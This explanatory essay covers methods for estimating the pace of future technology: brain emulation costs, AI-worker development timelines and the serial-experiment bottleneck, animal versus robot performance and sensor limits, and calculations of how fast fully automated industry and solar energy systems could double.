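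The 2025 reviewers do give dollar figures. A list of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), estimates that a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a bee, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could be possible within the decade. For larger animals, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses budgets of $1 billion to map a mouse brain and $100 billion to map a human one. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so mapping would have to cost no more than about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.20 for the human. Those budgets cover only the wiring, which was the easier part in the worm.

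According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, current methods still record only between tens of thousands and millions of neurons at a time, and even a few million is a small fraction of a mouse's brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so, as with fusion, slow progress so far is weak evidence about what a large programme could do.

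### Putting AI workers into the estimate

ERDA's planners varied the budget and asked when the reactor would arrive. In July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed something similar for AI in the Epoch AI newsletter essay already mentioned (the views are theirs, not necessarily the institute's). They were responding to predictions that a year or two after AI systems take over AI research, the world will have nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. They write that people have argued at length about how capable the AIs would be, but hardly at all about how hard these technologies are to develop.

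Under the proposed method, analysts would define a technology, state their assumptions about the AI workers, and estimate the time or resources needed. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. An analyst might assume that each AI system can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip.

Denain and Ho consider the objection that people have already done this. Economists have estimated how much AI could speed up GDP growth, but a growth rate doesn't show whether anyone could build a particular machine. Others point out that fruit fly populations double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast but is weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineers come closer to this kind of analysis, but they rarely say who would do the work. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong,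 for example, used a published probe design and physics to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis that includes assumptions about AI labour, Damon Binder's work on energy production.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to be useful. Denain and Ho answer that finding a plausible path to a technology, given enough resources, is in some ways easier than predicting when it will arrive. That is true of finding a path, but their last step is to estimate development time, which also requires the analyst to allow for dead ends.

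Critics also say that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho's lower bound, based on weaker AIs, answers this objection only if the weaker AIs succeed. If a billion AIs at the level of human experts couldn't build the probe within ten years, smarter ones still might. Denain and Ho claim only that such a negative result would show people which AI abilities they disagree about, which seems right.

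### When experiments have to wait for each other

The hardest part of such an estimate is converting workers into time. Suppose a programme needs ten experiments, and nobody can design one until the previous one has finished. Each takes a year to run, and designing and analysing it takes 200 person-years of work. With N researchers who divide the work perfectly, the programme takes

10 × (1 + 200/N) years

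| Researchers | Years of thinking | Years of experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 10 | 10.002 |

The first tenfold increase in the workforce saves 18 years, and the next saves less than two. No workforce, however large, can finish in under ten years. AI workers who think a hundred times faster face the same limit, because they still have to wait for the experiment. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

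The formula also overestimates how much large teams get done. Frederick Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, since the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to coordinate with. Copies of one AI system might lose less time this way, but they would still have to divide up the work and combine the results.

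To get below ten years, the researchers have to change the experiments. They can make each one shorter or smaller, use a better theory to skip some, or run experiments before they know which ones they need. Suppose each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. The team could run one experiment and all three possible successors at the same time, then throw away two of the results. Five rounds of four experiments would finish the programme in about five years, with 20 experiments instead of ten. Running all ten stages at once would take 29,524 experiments, and it would work only if the team could foresee every possible outcome.

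ERDA's plan follows the same pattern. In Logic III, building the three reactors takes 19 years, because each waits for the one before. Moving from Logic III to Logic IV raises average spending by 25 per cent and saves five years, whereas moving from Logic IV to Logic V raises it by 68 per cent and saves three. Even in Logic V, the planners assumed only that they could cut construction times to a practical minimum.

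Some research is much easier than this to do in parallel. A hundred microscopes can image a hundred slices of a brain at once, so a bigger budget should speed up mapping the brain's wiring almost in proportion. But recording how a young mouse learns takes at least as long as the mouse takes to learn, whatever the budget.

With a billion AI workers, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many experiments have to run one after another and how long each takes. Ten experiments of a month each would take less than a year, while forty of a year each would take four decades. Fusion researchers have built enough machines to make a reasonable guess at both numbers. Nobody has comparable experience with molecular factories, so two people who agree about the AIs could still disagree by decades about when a factory would be ready.

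## What do animals and sensors show about how good robots could become?

Some living things already run and handle objects extremely well. For robot designers, they are existence proofs, actual examples showing that such performance is physically possible. A goat that crosses a boulder field, for instance, proves that a 50-kilogram object can do so on a goat's supply of energy.

The goat doesn't prove that engineers could build such an object from motors, batteries and metal, since a goat contains none of these. It also doesn't show how long the work would take. Burden, Libby and colleagues point out in *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024) that animals have had between a thousand and ten million times as many generations to improve as robots have. But evolution searches without direction and can't pass an improvement from a cockroach to a cheetah, whereas engineers can copy a good idea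 from one robot to the next.

Animals don't set an upper limit on how good robots could become. An animal has to grow from a single cell, heal its own injuries and carry organs for reproduction, while a robot doesn't have to do any of this. A cyclist easily overtakes a runner with equally strong legs, so human muscle can move a person faster than running allows.

An animal's abilities give a lower bound on what physics allows. Establishing a lower bound on what engineers can build from known parts requires showing that those parts are good enough.

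### Comparing animals and robots part by part

Burden and colleagues compared running animals with legged robots in a review for the journal *Science Robotics*. They first judged whole animals and robots on range, agility and robustness, and found animals ahead on all three. Then they divided each runner into five subsystems and compared those separately. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) gives the figures.

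| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Engineered parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy per kg (kWh) | 6.7 | Petrol engine 2.7, battery 0.2 |
| Power | Sustained output per kg (kW) | 1.2 | Petrol engine 0.2, battery 10.9 |
| Power | Refuelling rate per kg (kW) | 0.8 | Petrol 28,500, battery 0.2 |
| Frame | Stiffness divided by density (MPa m³/kg) | Under 10 | Carbon fibre 71, metals under 30 |
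| Frame | Strength divided by density (kPa m³/kg) | Under 90 | Carbon fibre 516, metals under 200 |
| Actuation | Peak torque per kg (Nm) | 6 to 133 | Electric motor 14 to 164 |
| Actuation | Power per kg (W) | 50 to 350 | Electric motor 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Sensing | Faintest detectable light | 1 photon | 1 photon |
| Sensing | Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensing | Number of strain sensors | 100 to 10,000 | About 10 |
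| Control | Signal delay, as a share of the leg's natural period | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
| Control | Neurons, real or artificial | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

A kilogram of fat releases 39.5 megajoules. Fat cells are 87 per cent fat, and cells turn about 70 per cent of its energy into a form that muscles can use, so a kilogram of fat cells provides about 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kilowatt-hours.

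Engineered parts match or beat animal parts on most of these measures. Animals are clearly ahead in stored energy, the number of strain sensors spread through the body, and the size of their neural networks. Nobody knows how much network size matters for running, though some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

The whole animals were still much better. The longest walk by a legged robot on one battery charge was 65 kilometres, which a machine called Ranger covered in 31 hours. Per kilogram and per kilometre, it used half as much energy as a walking person, but it needed a smooth track, and a small rock could trip it. Many insects and lizards can shed a limb to distract a predator and then run away on the rest, whereas most robots cope badly with a damaged leg or a heavy load.

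### Is integration what robots lack?

Burden and colleagues conclude that robots run worse than animals mainly because engineers don't know how to combine good parts. They support this with a thought experiment about a cyborg with the best parts of animals and machines, including fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, distributed sensors and fast electronic wiring. They suspect that roboticists could not make it as agile or robust as a real animal, even in a computer simulation with an unbreakable frame and ideal motors.

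They name four obstacles. The first is that engineers have few agreed measures of agility or robustness, so they often can't tell whether a new design is better. The second is trade-offs between parts, as when a bigger battery stores more energy but adds weight. The third is emergence, meaning that the assembled machine behaves in ways nobody could have predicted from its parts. The fourth is the number of possible designs. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible versions, far too many to try.

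As a remedy, they propose developing small groups of parts together. One existing example is a joint that combines a motor, a spring, a sensor and a simple controller. The spring lets the joint give way when something pushes it, which a highly geared motor does badly on its own.

The cyborg argument is weaker than the table. Nobody ran the simulation, and the conclusion follows by elimination, so it depends on the five subsystems and the chosen measures covering everything important. Figures for torque and power, for example, miss two advantages of muscle: it comes in almost any shape, and it keeps working when some of its fibres fail.

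Comparing parts one at a time can also make either animals or machines look better than they are. No single engineered power source is best on all three power measures, because the petrol engine stores far more energy and the battery delivers far more power. Fat looks better in the table than it would in a complete runner. It stores about 30 times as much usable energy per kilogram as a battery, but muscles turn only about 30 per cent of the energy they receive into movement, while electric motors can exceed 90 per cent. Accounting for these losses reduces fat's advantage to about ten times.

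The gaps in range, agility and robustness may also have different explanations. Ranger already walked more efficiently than a person, so its shorter range on a smooth track came from one part, its battery. The integration of its parts is a more convincing explanation for why a small rock could trip it.

### Running robots in 2026

In 2024, Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were still faster than robots at every size. Two years later, humanoid robots were beating the best human runners on flat ground.

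| Race | Best robot in 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Half-marathon, steering itself | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Humanoid robots improved very quickly at running. Only 6 of 21 robots finished the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026 Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, took less than a third of that time. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished two minutes earlier, but the rules favoured robots that navigated on their own. About 40 per cent of the entrants did so, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*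 (2026).

The sprint times come from the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August. Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives the previous year's best as 21.50 seconds. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra won in 8.64 seconds.

The robot Lightning reached 14.5 metres per second in a test, according to 444's *Usain Bolt világcsúcsánál is gyorsabban futotta le a 100 métert* (2026). Engineers therefore no longer need an animal to show that running fast on a flat track is possible, although Lightning's speed is only about half the top speed of a cheetah.

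These results partly support Burden and colleagues. The robots still run on motors and batteries, so there was evidently a lot of room to improve by using familiar technology better. But better hardware also helped. Honor's engineers credited long legs and a liquid-cooling system, and by August they had lengthened the legs by another 10 centimetres. Cooling matters because heat limits how long a motor can work hard, which peak torque doesn't measure. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thought the half-marathon reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any great scientific advance.

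Robustness has improved much less. The robot Lightning hit a barricade near the end of the half-marathon and fell, and people had to help it up. The sprinters could not stop after the finish and ran at full speed into a padded wall. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told reporters that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes (ETV Bharat, *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record*, 2026). Robot builders also consider sprinting the easy part, according to Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

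Falls are also dangerous to bystanders. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since 1992, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so a leg swinging at the same speed hits with at least eight times the energy. The apparent safety of a small humanoid is therefore poor evidence that a large one would be safe.

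### The best any controller could do with a given sensor

Runners and their records give lower bounds. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives upper bounds on how well a robot could do a task with the sensor it has. These bounds apply to every controller, from a few lines of code to a neural network with billions of parameters, however it is trained, because a controller can't act on information that its sensor never gave it.

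For a task with a single decision, scored from 0 to 1, the method needs two numbers. One is q, the best average score that a robot could get without looking, by always taking the same action. The other is I, the number of bits that a sensor reading reveals, on average, about the robot and its surroundings. The highest possible average score is then at most the largest p for which

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

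Majumdar and colleagues call this largest p the task-relevant information potential. It is higher when the sensor reveals more or when the task is easier to do without the sensor.

Suppose a robot faces ten doors, only one of which is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. Without a sensor, it chooses the safe door 10 per cent of the time. If its sensor provides one bit of information, the formula gives a limit of about 58 per cent. A sensor that identifies the safe door 58 per cent of the time and indicates a random wrong one otherwise reaches this limit. A sensor that shows only whether the safe door is among the left five or the right five also provides one bit, but with it the robot succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The limit is correct for both sensors but is a useful estimate only for the first.

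Majumdar and colleagues' most realistic example is a robot that has to get past six cylinders placed randomly in front of it. It takes one reading from a depth sensor, which measures distance along several rays, each with a typical error of 0.3 metres and a 5 per cent chance of missing an obstacle. The robot then chooses one of ten preset paths. It scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if it hits something, so its average score is its chance of a safe passage.

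With five rays, the limit is 79 per cent. The researchers then trained a small neural network to choose paths using a sensor with 50 rays, and it got through about 86 per cent of the time. The 50-ray sensor is therefore better for this task, because no amount of computing power or training data would let a robot with the five-ray sensor match the small network.

They extended the method to tasks with several decisions by working backward from the last one. In a puzzle where a robot must reach a goal without stepping into lava, they gave the robot a sensor that provided no information. The method limited its score to 3.5 points out of a possible 5. A fixed sequence of moves (left, right, right) scores 3.425, so the limit could not have been much lower.

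Calculating these bounds requires an accurate model of the sensor and a finite list of actions, and it becomes very slow for long tasks. The 0.79 bound was estimated from random samples and holds with 95 per cent confidence. It applies only to a robot that looks once and picks one of those ten paths. A robot that crept forward and looked again might exceed it, much as V.90 modems exceeded the limit that seemed to apply to telephone lines.

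Majumdar and colleagues begin by asking whether a car with only cameras can be as safe as one that also has other sensors. People drive mainly by sight, which proves that good driving is possible with eyes as informative as ours, plus hearing and a sense of balance. This proof applies to a camera only if it captures at least as much as an eye does, including at night and in glare. A sensor bound could in principle show that a particular camera is not good enough, but real driving is far more complicated than the examples above.

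### Why hands are harder to reason about

People show that skilled handling of objects is possible, but nobody knows which parts of a human hand and brain a robot would have to copy. The upper bounds on robot performance are weak too, because Majumdar and colleagues' method needs a model of how the world behaves and of the sensor readings that would result, and engineers don't have a good one for the moment when fingers touch something. The outcome of that contact depends on friction, tiny bends in the material and roughness too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

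That example comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He notes that simulated practice works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. This probably helps explain why robots have improved much faster at running than at handling objects.

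Goldberg's main argument is that robots have far less training data than language models do. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need recordings that pair video with the exact commands sent to the motors, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth. People had gathered most of this data by repeatedly steering robots through the same task by remote control. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount of data would arrive in 100,000 years.

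He doesn't expect the rate to stay the same. If the total doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years' worth in 17 years. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would collect that much in ten years. That many robots is no longer unrealistic, since two Chinese companies each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, according to the Associated Press. But the robots would have to spend those years on varied and useful work, which they can't yet do.

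Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs that robots can already do with the help of conventional engineering, and recording everything. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is more than his largest general collection, but it covers only one kind of task. Internet video could supply more variety. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat pictures.

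Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. A child can tie shoelaces and butter bread after ten years of experience, so 100,000 years can't be a minimum for every learner. But a child starts with an evolved brain and very sensitive hands, and a robot may need more data to make up for lacking both.

### The argument about touch

Brooks thinks the humanoid companies are collecting too little data, and the wrong kind. When he wrote, Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. Figure argued that a humanoid sees and moves much like a person, so it can learn directly from everyday human video.

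Brooks replies that the great successes of machine learning relied on people first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech recognisers usually receive sound already divided into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image recognisers receive pixels in a grid and process them with a network partly inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Engineers have spent more than a century learning to record and transmit sound and pictures so that people can understand them elsewhere, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back.

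Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

But she did light it. The experiment shows that someone who has learned a task with touch does it much worse without touch. As one of Brooks's readers objected, it doesn't show whether a machine could learn the task another way. Another reader offered a counterexample, Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she has made a remarkably independent life, but that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

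Brooks's best example is reaching into a bag to find something by feel. A camera on a robot's head receives almost no information about what is in the bag, so no amount of training would let the robot do much better than guess. This is the same kind of argument as Majumdar and colleagues', and it holds for any controller. The argument doesn't apply to a robot with a camera in its fingertips or even a crude sense of touch, and he says he doesn't object to such solutions.

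A third reader pointed out that sceptics had once said machines could never master language from text alone, without any experience of the things that words refer to. Large language models then became fluent. This is a good reason not to dismiss training on video on principle, but language models learned from text and produce text, whereas a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which video doesn't record.

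The evidence from 2026 is thin, but it doesn't suggest that robots' hands are catching up with their legs. The August games included household and hotel tasks, but the *People's Daily* wrote that week that housekeeping and caregiving robots were still in the "pilot and validation phase". According to 444, humanoids were still used mainly for research and demonstrations.

People in this debate often treat different kinds of claims as if they conflicted. The Robot Report sets Goldberg against Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and Nvidia, who believe that training on large amounts of data will produce robot surgeons and butlers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees only about how soon.

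| Claim | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Something can be as dexterous as a person | Possibility | Nothing, since people are |
| No controller can exceed 79% on the obstacle task with the five-ray sensor | Possibility (upper bound) | A mistake in the proof, the sampling or the sensor model |
| Robots can't learn human dexterity from video alone | Particular method | A robot that does |
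| A general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model | Particular method | One trained on far less |
| No humanoid with even minimal dexterity will be in profitable use for more than ten years | Forecast | One in profitable use before late 2035 |
| Humanoids will perform surgery within a few years | Forecast | The years pass without one |

The last two claims could be hard to settle even when their dates arrive. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks most will have wheels instead of feet and many will have two-fingered grippers instead of hands. If such a machine is stacking shelves at a profit in 2034, both sides could say they were right, unless they have agreed beforehand on what counts as a humanoid.

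## How fast could fully automated industry grow?

If robots could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, they could build more robots and factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. The speed of growth would then depend mainly on how long a set of machines takes to copy itself. Engineers tried to design such a set more than forty years ago.

### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

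In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study what automation could do in space. One team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design.

The first factory, or "seed", would weigh 100 tons. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team assumed this weight partly because NASA could plausibly land that much with the rockets it expected to have. Paving robots would melt the soil into a hard floor, and mining robots would dig up raw material. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful elements, a fabrication section would turn these into parts, and an assembly section would build new machines. A computer would direct the work,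 and a canopy of solar cells would supply the power. The team sized the seed to produce another 100 tons of factory a year, so the one-year replication time was closer to a design target than a result.

The factory could not make everything it needed. The team expected 4 to 10 per cent of each copy to come from Earth, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings. It called these items "vitamins".

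Even a small share of imports becomes a problem if the number of factories keeps doubling every year. After ten years there would be 1,024 factories. If the vitamins imported from Earth make up 4 to 10 per cent of each factory's weight, the 512 factories built in the tenth year would need about 2,000 to 5,000 tons of vitamins, and those built the next year would need twice as much. Lunar industry could then grow only as fast as the supply of rockets from Earth.

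Freitas (1981) wrote that existing automation technology made it feasible to design such a factory, which is a weaker claim than that the factory would run without people. If it didn't, the team's fallback was for workers on Earth to operate the machines by remote control, or for people to live in the factory and help it replicate.

### The American economy as a self-copying factory

Industry on Earth already makes its own "vitamins", the parts that a smaller self-copying system would have to import. In the four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated how fast industry could copy itself if robots did all the work. Parts 1 to 3 use current or past production methods. Part 4 allows decades of engineering advances but excludes speculative technology such as molecular manufacturing.

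Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry holds. A one-industry example shows how to get a growth rate from such data. Suppose $100 of machines can produce $80 of new machines a year, and $10 of that has to replace machines that wear out. If nobody consumes anything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. The new machines also start producing, so the stock doubles in

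doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate

or about one year. With hundreds of industries, the analyst has to find the mix in which all of them can grow together, because extra steel is useless without machine tools to shape it. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute the fastest rate at which such a mix can grow.

Binder applies this to 398 American industries as they were in 2017. Each row of the table includes the costs from the rows above it and adds one more.

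| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants running day and night with normal downtime (years) | Doubling time, no downtime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. He has to assume that the robot can do the job, which no robot can do yet.

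These are top speeds for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output today but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. If half of all output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, electricity production would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

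Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes the robots can choose better methods. They wouldn't need offices, could bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones, and could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also bring back old methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which is an advantage if labour is nearly free. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent decades replacing workers with equipment. With all these changes, his central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

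The figures from Part 1 are an upper bound for an automated economy that uses only 2017 methods. If the robots are as capable as Binder assumes, the figures are also roughly a lower bound for an economy that can improve on those methods, because every process in the tables has already run in real factories.

### Why energy payback time limits growth

Part 4 begins with energy, because the industries that supply it take the longest to reproduce themselves. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar farm has a payback time of T days and all its output goes into building more solar farms, it can add at most 1/T of its own capacity each day. Therefore

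growth rate ≤ 1/T

A solar farm that takes ten days to generate the energy used to build it can add a tenth of its capacity each day. The new panels also supply energy for building more panels, so capacity doubles in about seven days instead of ten. Unless people find ways to use less energy for the same output, an economy that runs on these farms can't keep growing faster than the farms do.

Today's large silicon solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so they could double every eight months at best. Most of the material in their panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. That durability matters little in an economy that doubles every few weeks. If the energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 7 million-fold in a year, and replacing the panels from the start of the year would take almost none of its output. Binder therefore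 designs every component to last just one year, so each can be much lighter.

### One solar grid, step by step

One of Binder's designs stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres. Its panels are sheets of plastic film that weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll them out and staple them to the ground. Inside the film, two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, absorb light.

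At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts 25 per cent of this to electricity, and dust, heat and other losses reduce that by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules, or about 0.10 megajoules for each watt of average output.

The panels' share rises to 0.154 megajoules in the full system, because the grid needs extra panels to make up for the power lost in the batteries and the line. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put in, which Binder accepts because iron ore is almost free.

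| Part of the grid | Energy to build it, per watt delivered (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 |
| Storage | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day. Dividing 0.90 megajoules by this gives an energy payback time of 10.4 days, so growth can't exceed 1/10.4 a day, or about 35 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about seven days. This is an instantaneous rate and doesn't imply that growth could continue for a year.

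Because this grid lasts only one year, people would have to rebuild it every year even if growth stopped. Making the materials would then take about 3 per cent of the energy the grid produced. The figure is 4 per cent for a panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it.

So far the calculation has treated factories as free. Binder's aluminium smelting pot takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62 terajoules to produce. The pot therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the pot works for years. But if the economy grows at a rate of g per day, its machines are on average only 1/g days old, so each has had only that long to repay its energy. Adding up all 36 processes needed for the grid gives a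 payback time, in days, of

T = 10.4 + 154g

Faster growth makes the machines younger and T longer, which lowers the limit on growth. The limit is the rate at which g equals 1/T, which is 0.054 a day, with T at about 18.7 days. This is equivalent to a growth rate of about 20 a year and a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lower the limit further. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, energy tied up for 16 days has to return twice as much, since it could have gone into something that doubled in the meantime. Binder estimates that most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build. The ones that run hottest would take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if heated too quickly. He also allows for the time materials spend in processing.

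| What the calculation counts | Highest growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to build the grid | 35 | 7 |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 20 | 13 |
| Delays in processing and construction as well | 16 | 16 |

The last row still assumes that materials move between factories instantly. Binder also tried delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, and the shortest doubling time for his designs stayed at about a month or less.

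The factory figures are the least reliable part of the calculation, because he had the AI model Claude size the plants and estimate how long they would take to build. As a check, he repeated the second row with today's kinds of factories, and the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, which is a big change but still a matter of weeks.

### An upper bound from one constraint

The 16-day figure depends on two claims. The first, about the design, is that people could build a grid this light that works for a year. Engineers haven't yet shown this. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries has run for only hundreds of hours. If the film needs a thicker moisture barrier, for example, the payback time gets longer and the limit on growth falls.

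The other claim is that an economy that depends on this grid can't double in less than about 16 days. This limit applies only to this design. The same method implies that a grid that uses its power on the spot and shuts down at night could double in about nine days.

Neither claim shows that a whole economy could double in 16 days. With today's methods and robot labour, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry, and on its own it would allow a growth rate of 9 a year. The whole economy could reach only 1.15, because each industry also has to supply machines and materials to the others. Binder calculates that if energy were free and nothing else changed, the rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. His solar grid would therefore make little difference unless engineers also found much faster ways to produce everything else.

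He makes much the same point, concluding that energy does not rule out doubling in weeks, and that whether the whole economy could double that fast depends on whether some other industry is slower. He thinks mining and smelting probably aren't slower. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from physical principles than a sheet of plastic film.

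### Chips, minerals, land and customers

Chips are the most disputed of these. In the comments under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader expected production of the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could compensate for slow construction by building more chip plants. But he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger category in his tables could hide a bottleneck. Input-output analysis has this weakness because a table that combines many products in one row can't show that one of them depends on a machine very few people know how to make.

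Minerals seem less of a problem, with some exceptions. Growing the American economy fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the prices expected for 2030 would lower the growth rate in Part 1 from 0.79 a year to between 0.45 and 0.50. The thin-film grid would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from the world's current power use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder thinks designers could do without caesium. Another commenter, who asked about gold and silver, had calculated that extracting today's output from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

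Land sets a firmer limit. By Binder's figures, panels on all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. A grid that doubled every 16 days would reach that in about a year if it began with one gigawatt, or in about four and a half months if it began with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Growth at the maximum rate could therefore last only a short time, and in practice it would end much earlier, since people also want land for farms, forests and homes.

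A third commenter asked who would buy all these products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One reply was that the factories' owners might not care about consumers, and could put the output into an arms race or a project to remake the world. That would make such growth possible, but as the commenter said, it describes a very particular future. The magazine essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more ordinary answer, which is that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand therefore wouldn't run out at once, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings.

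### What fast-breeding animals show

A year before Binder's series, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimated similar speeds using different reasoning. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, called the paper a rough research note. The paper describes three stages. In the first, AI systems tell human workers what to do and how to do it better, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots, at first doubling in number about once a year. In the third, molecular machines do the building.

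The one-year estimate is not fully independent of Binder's, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting one of the two methods behind it. That method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value of its annual output.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, it thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take three years. The next three would take a year and a half, the three after that nine months, and so on. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. Growth can't keep accelerating like this forever, so Forethought needed some idea of how fast machines could ever replicate.

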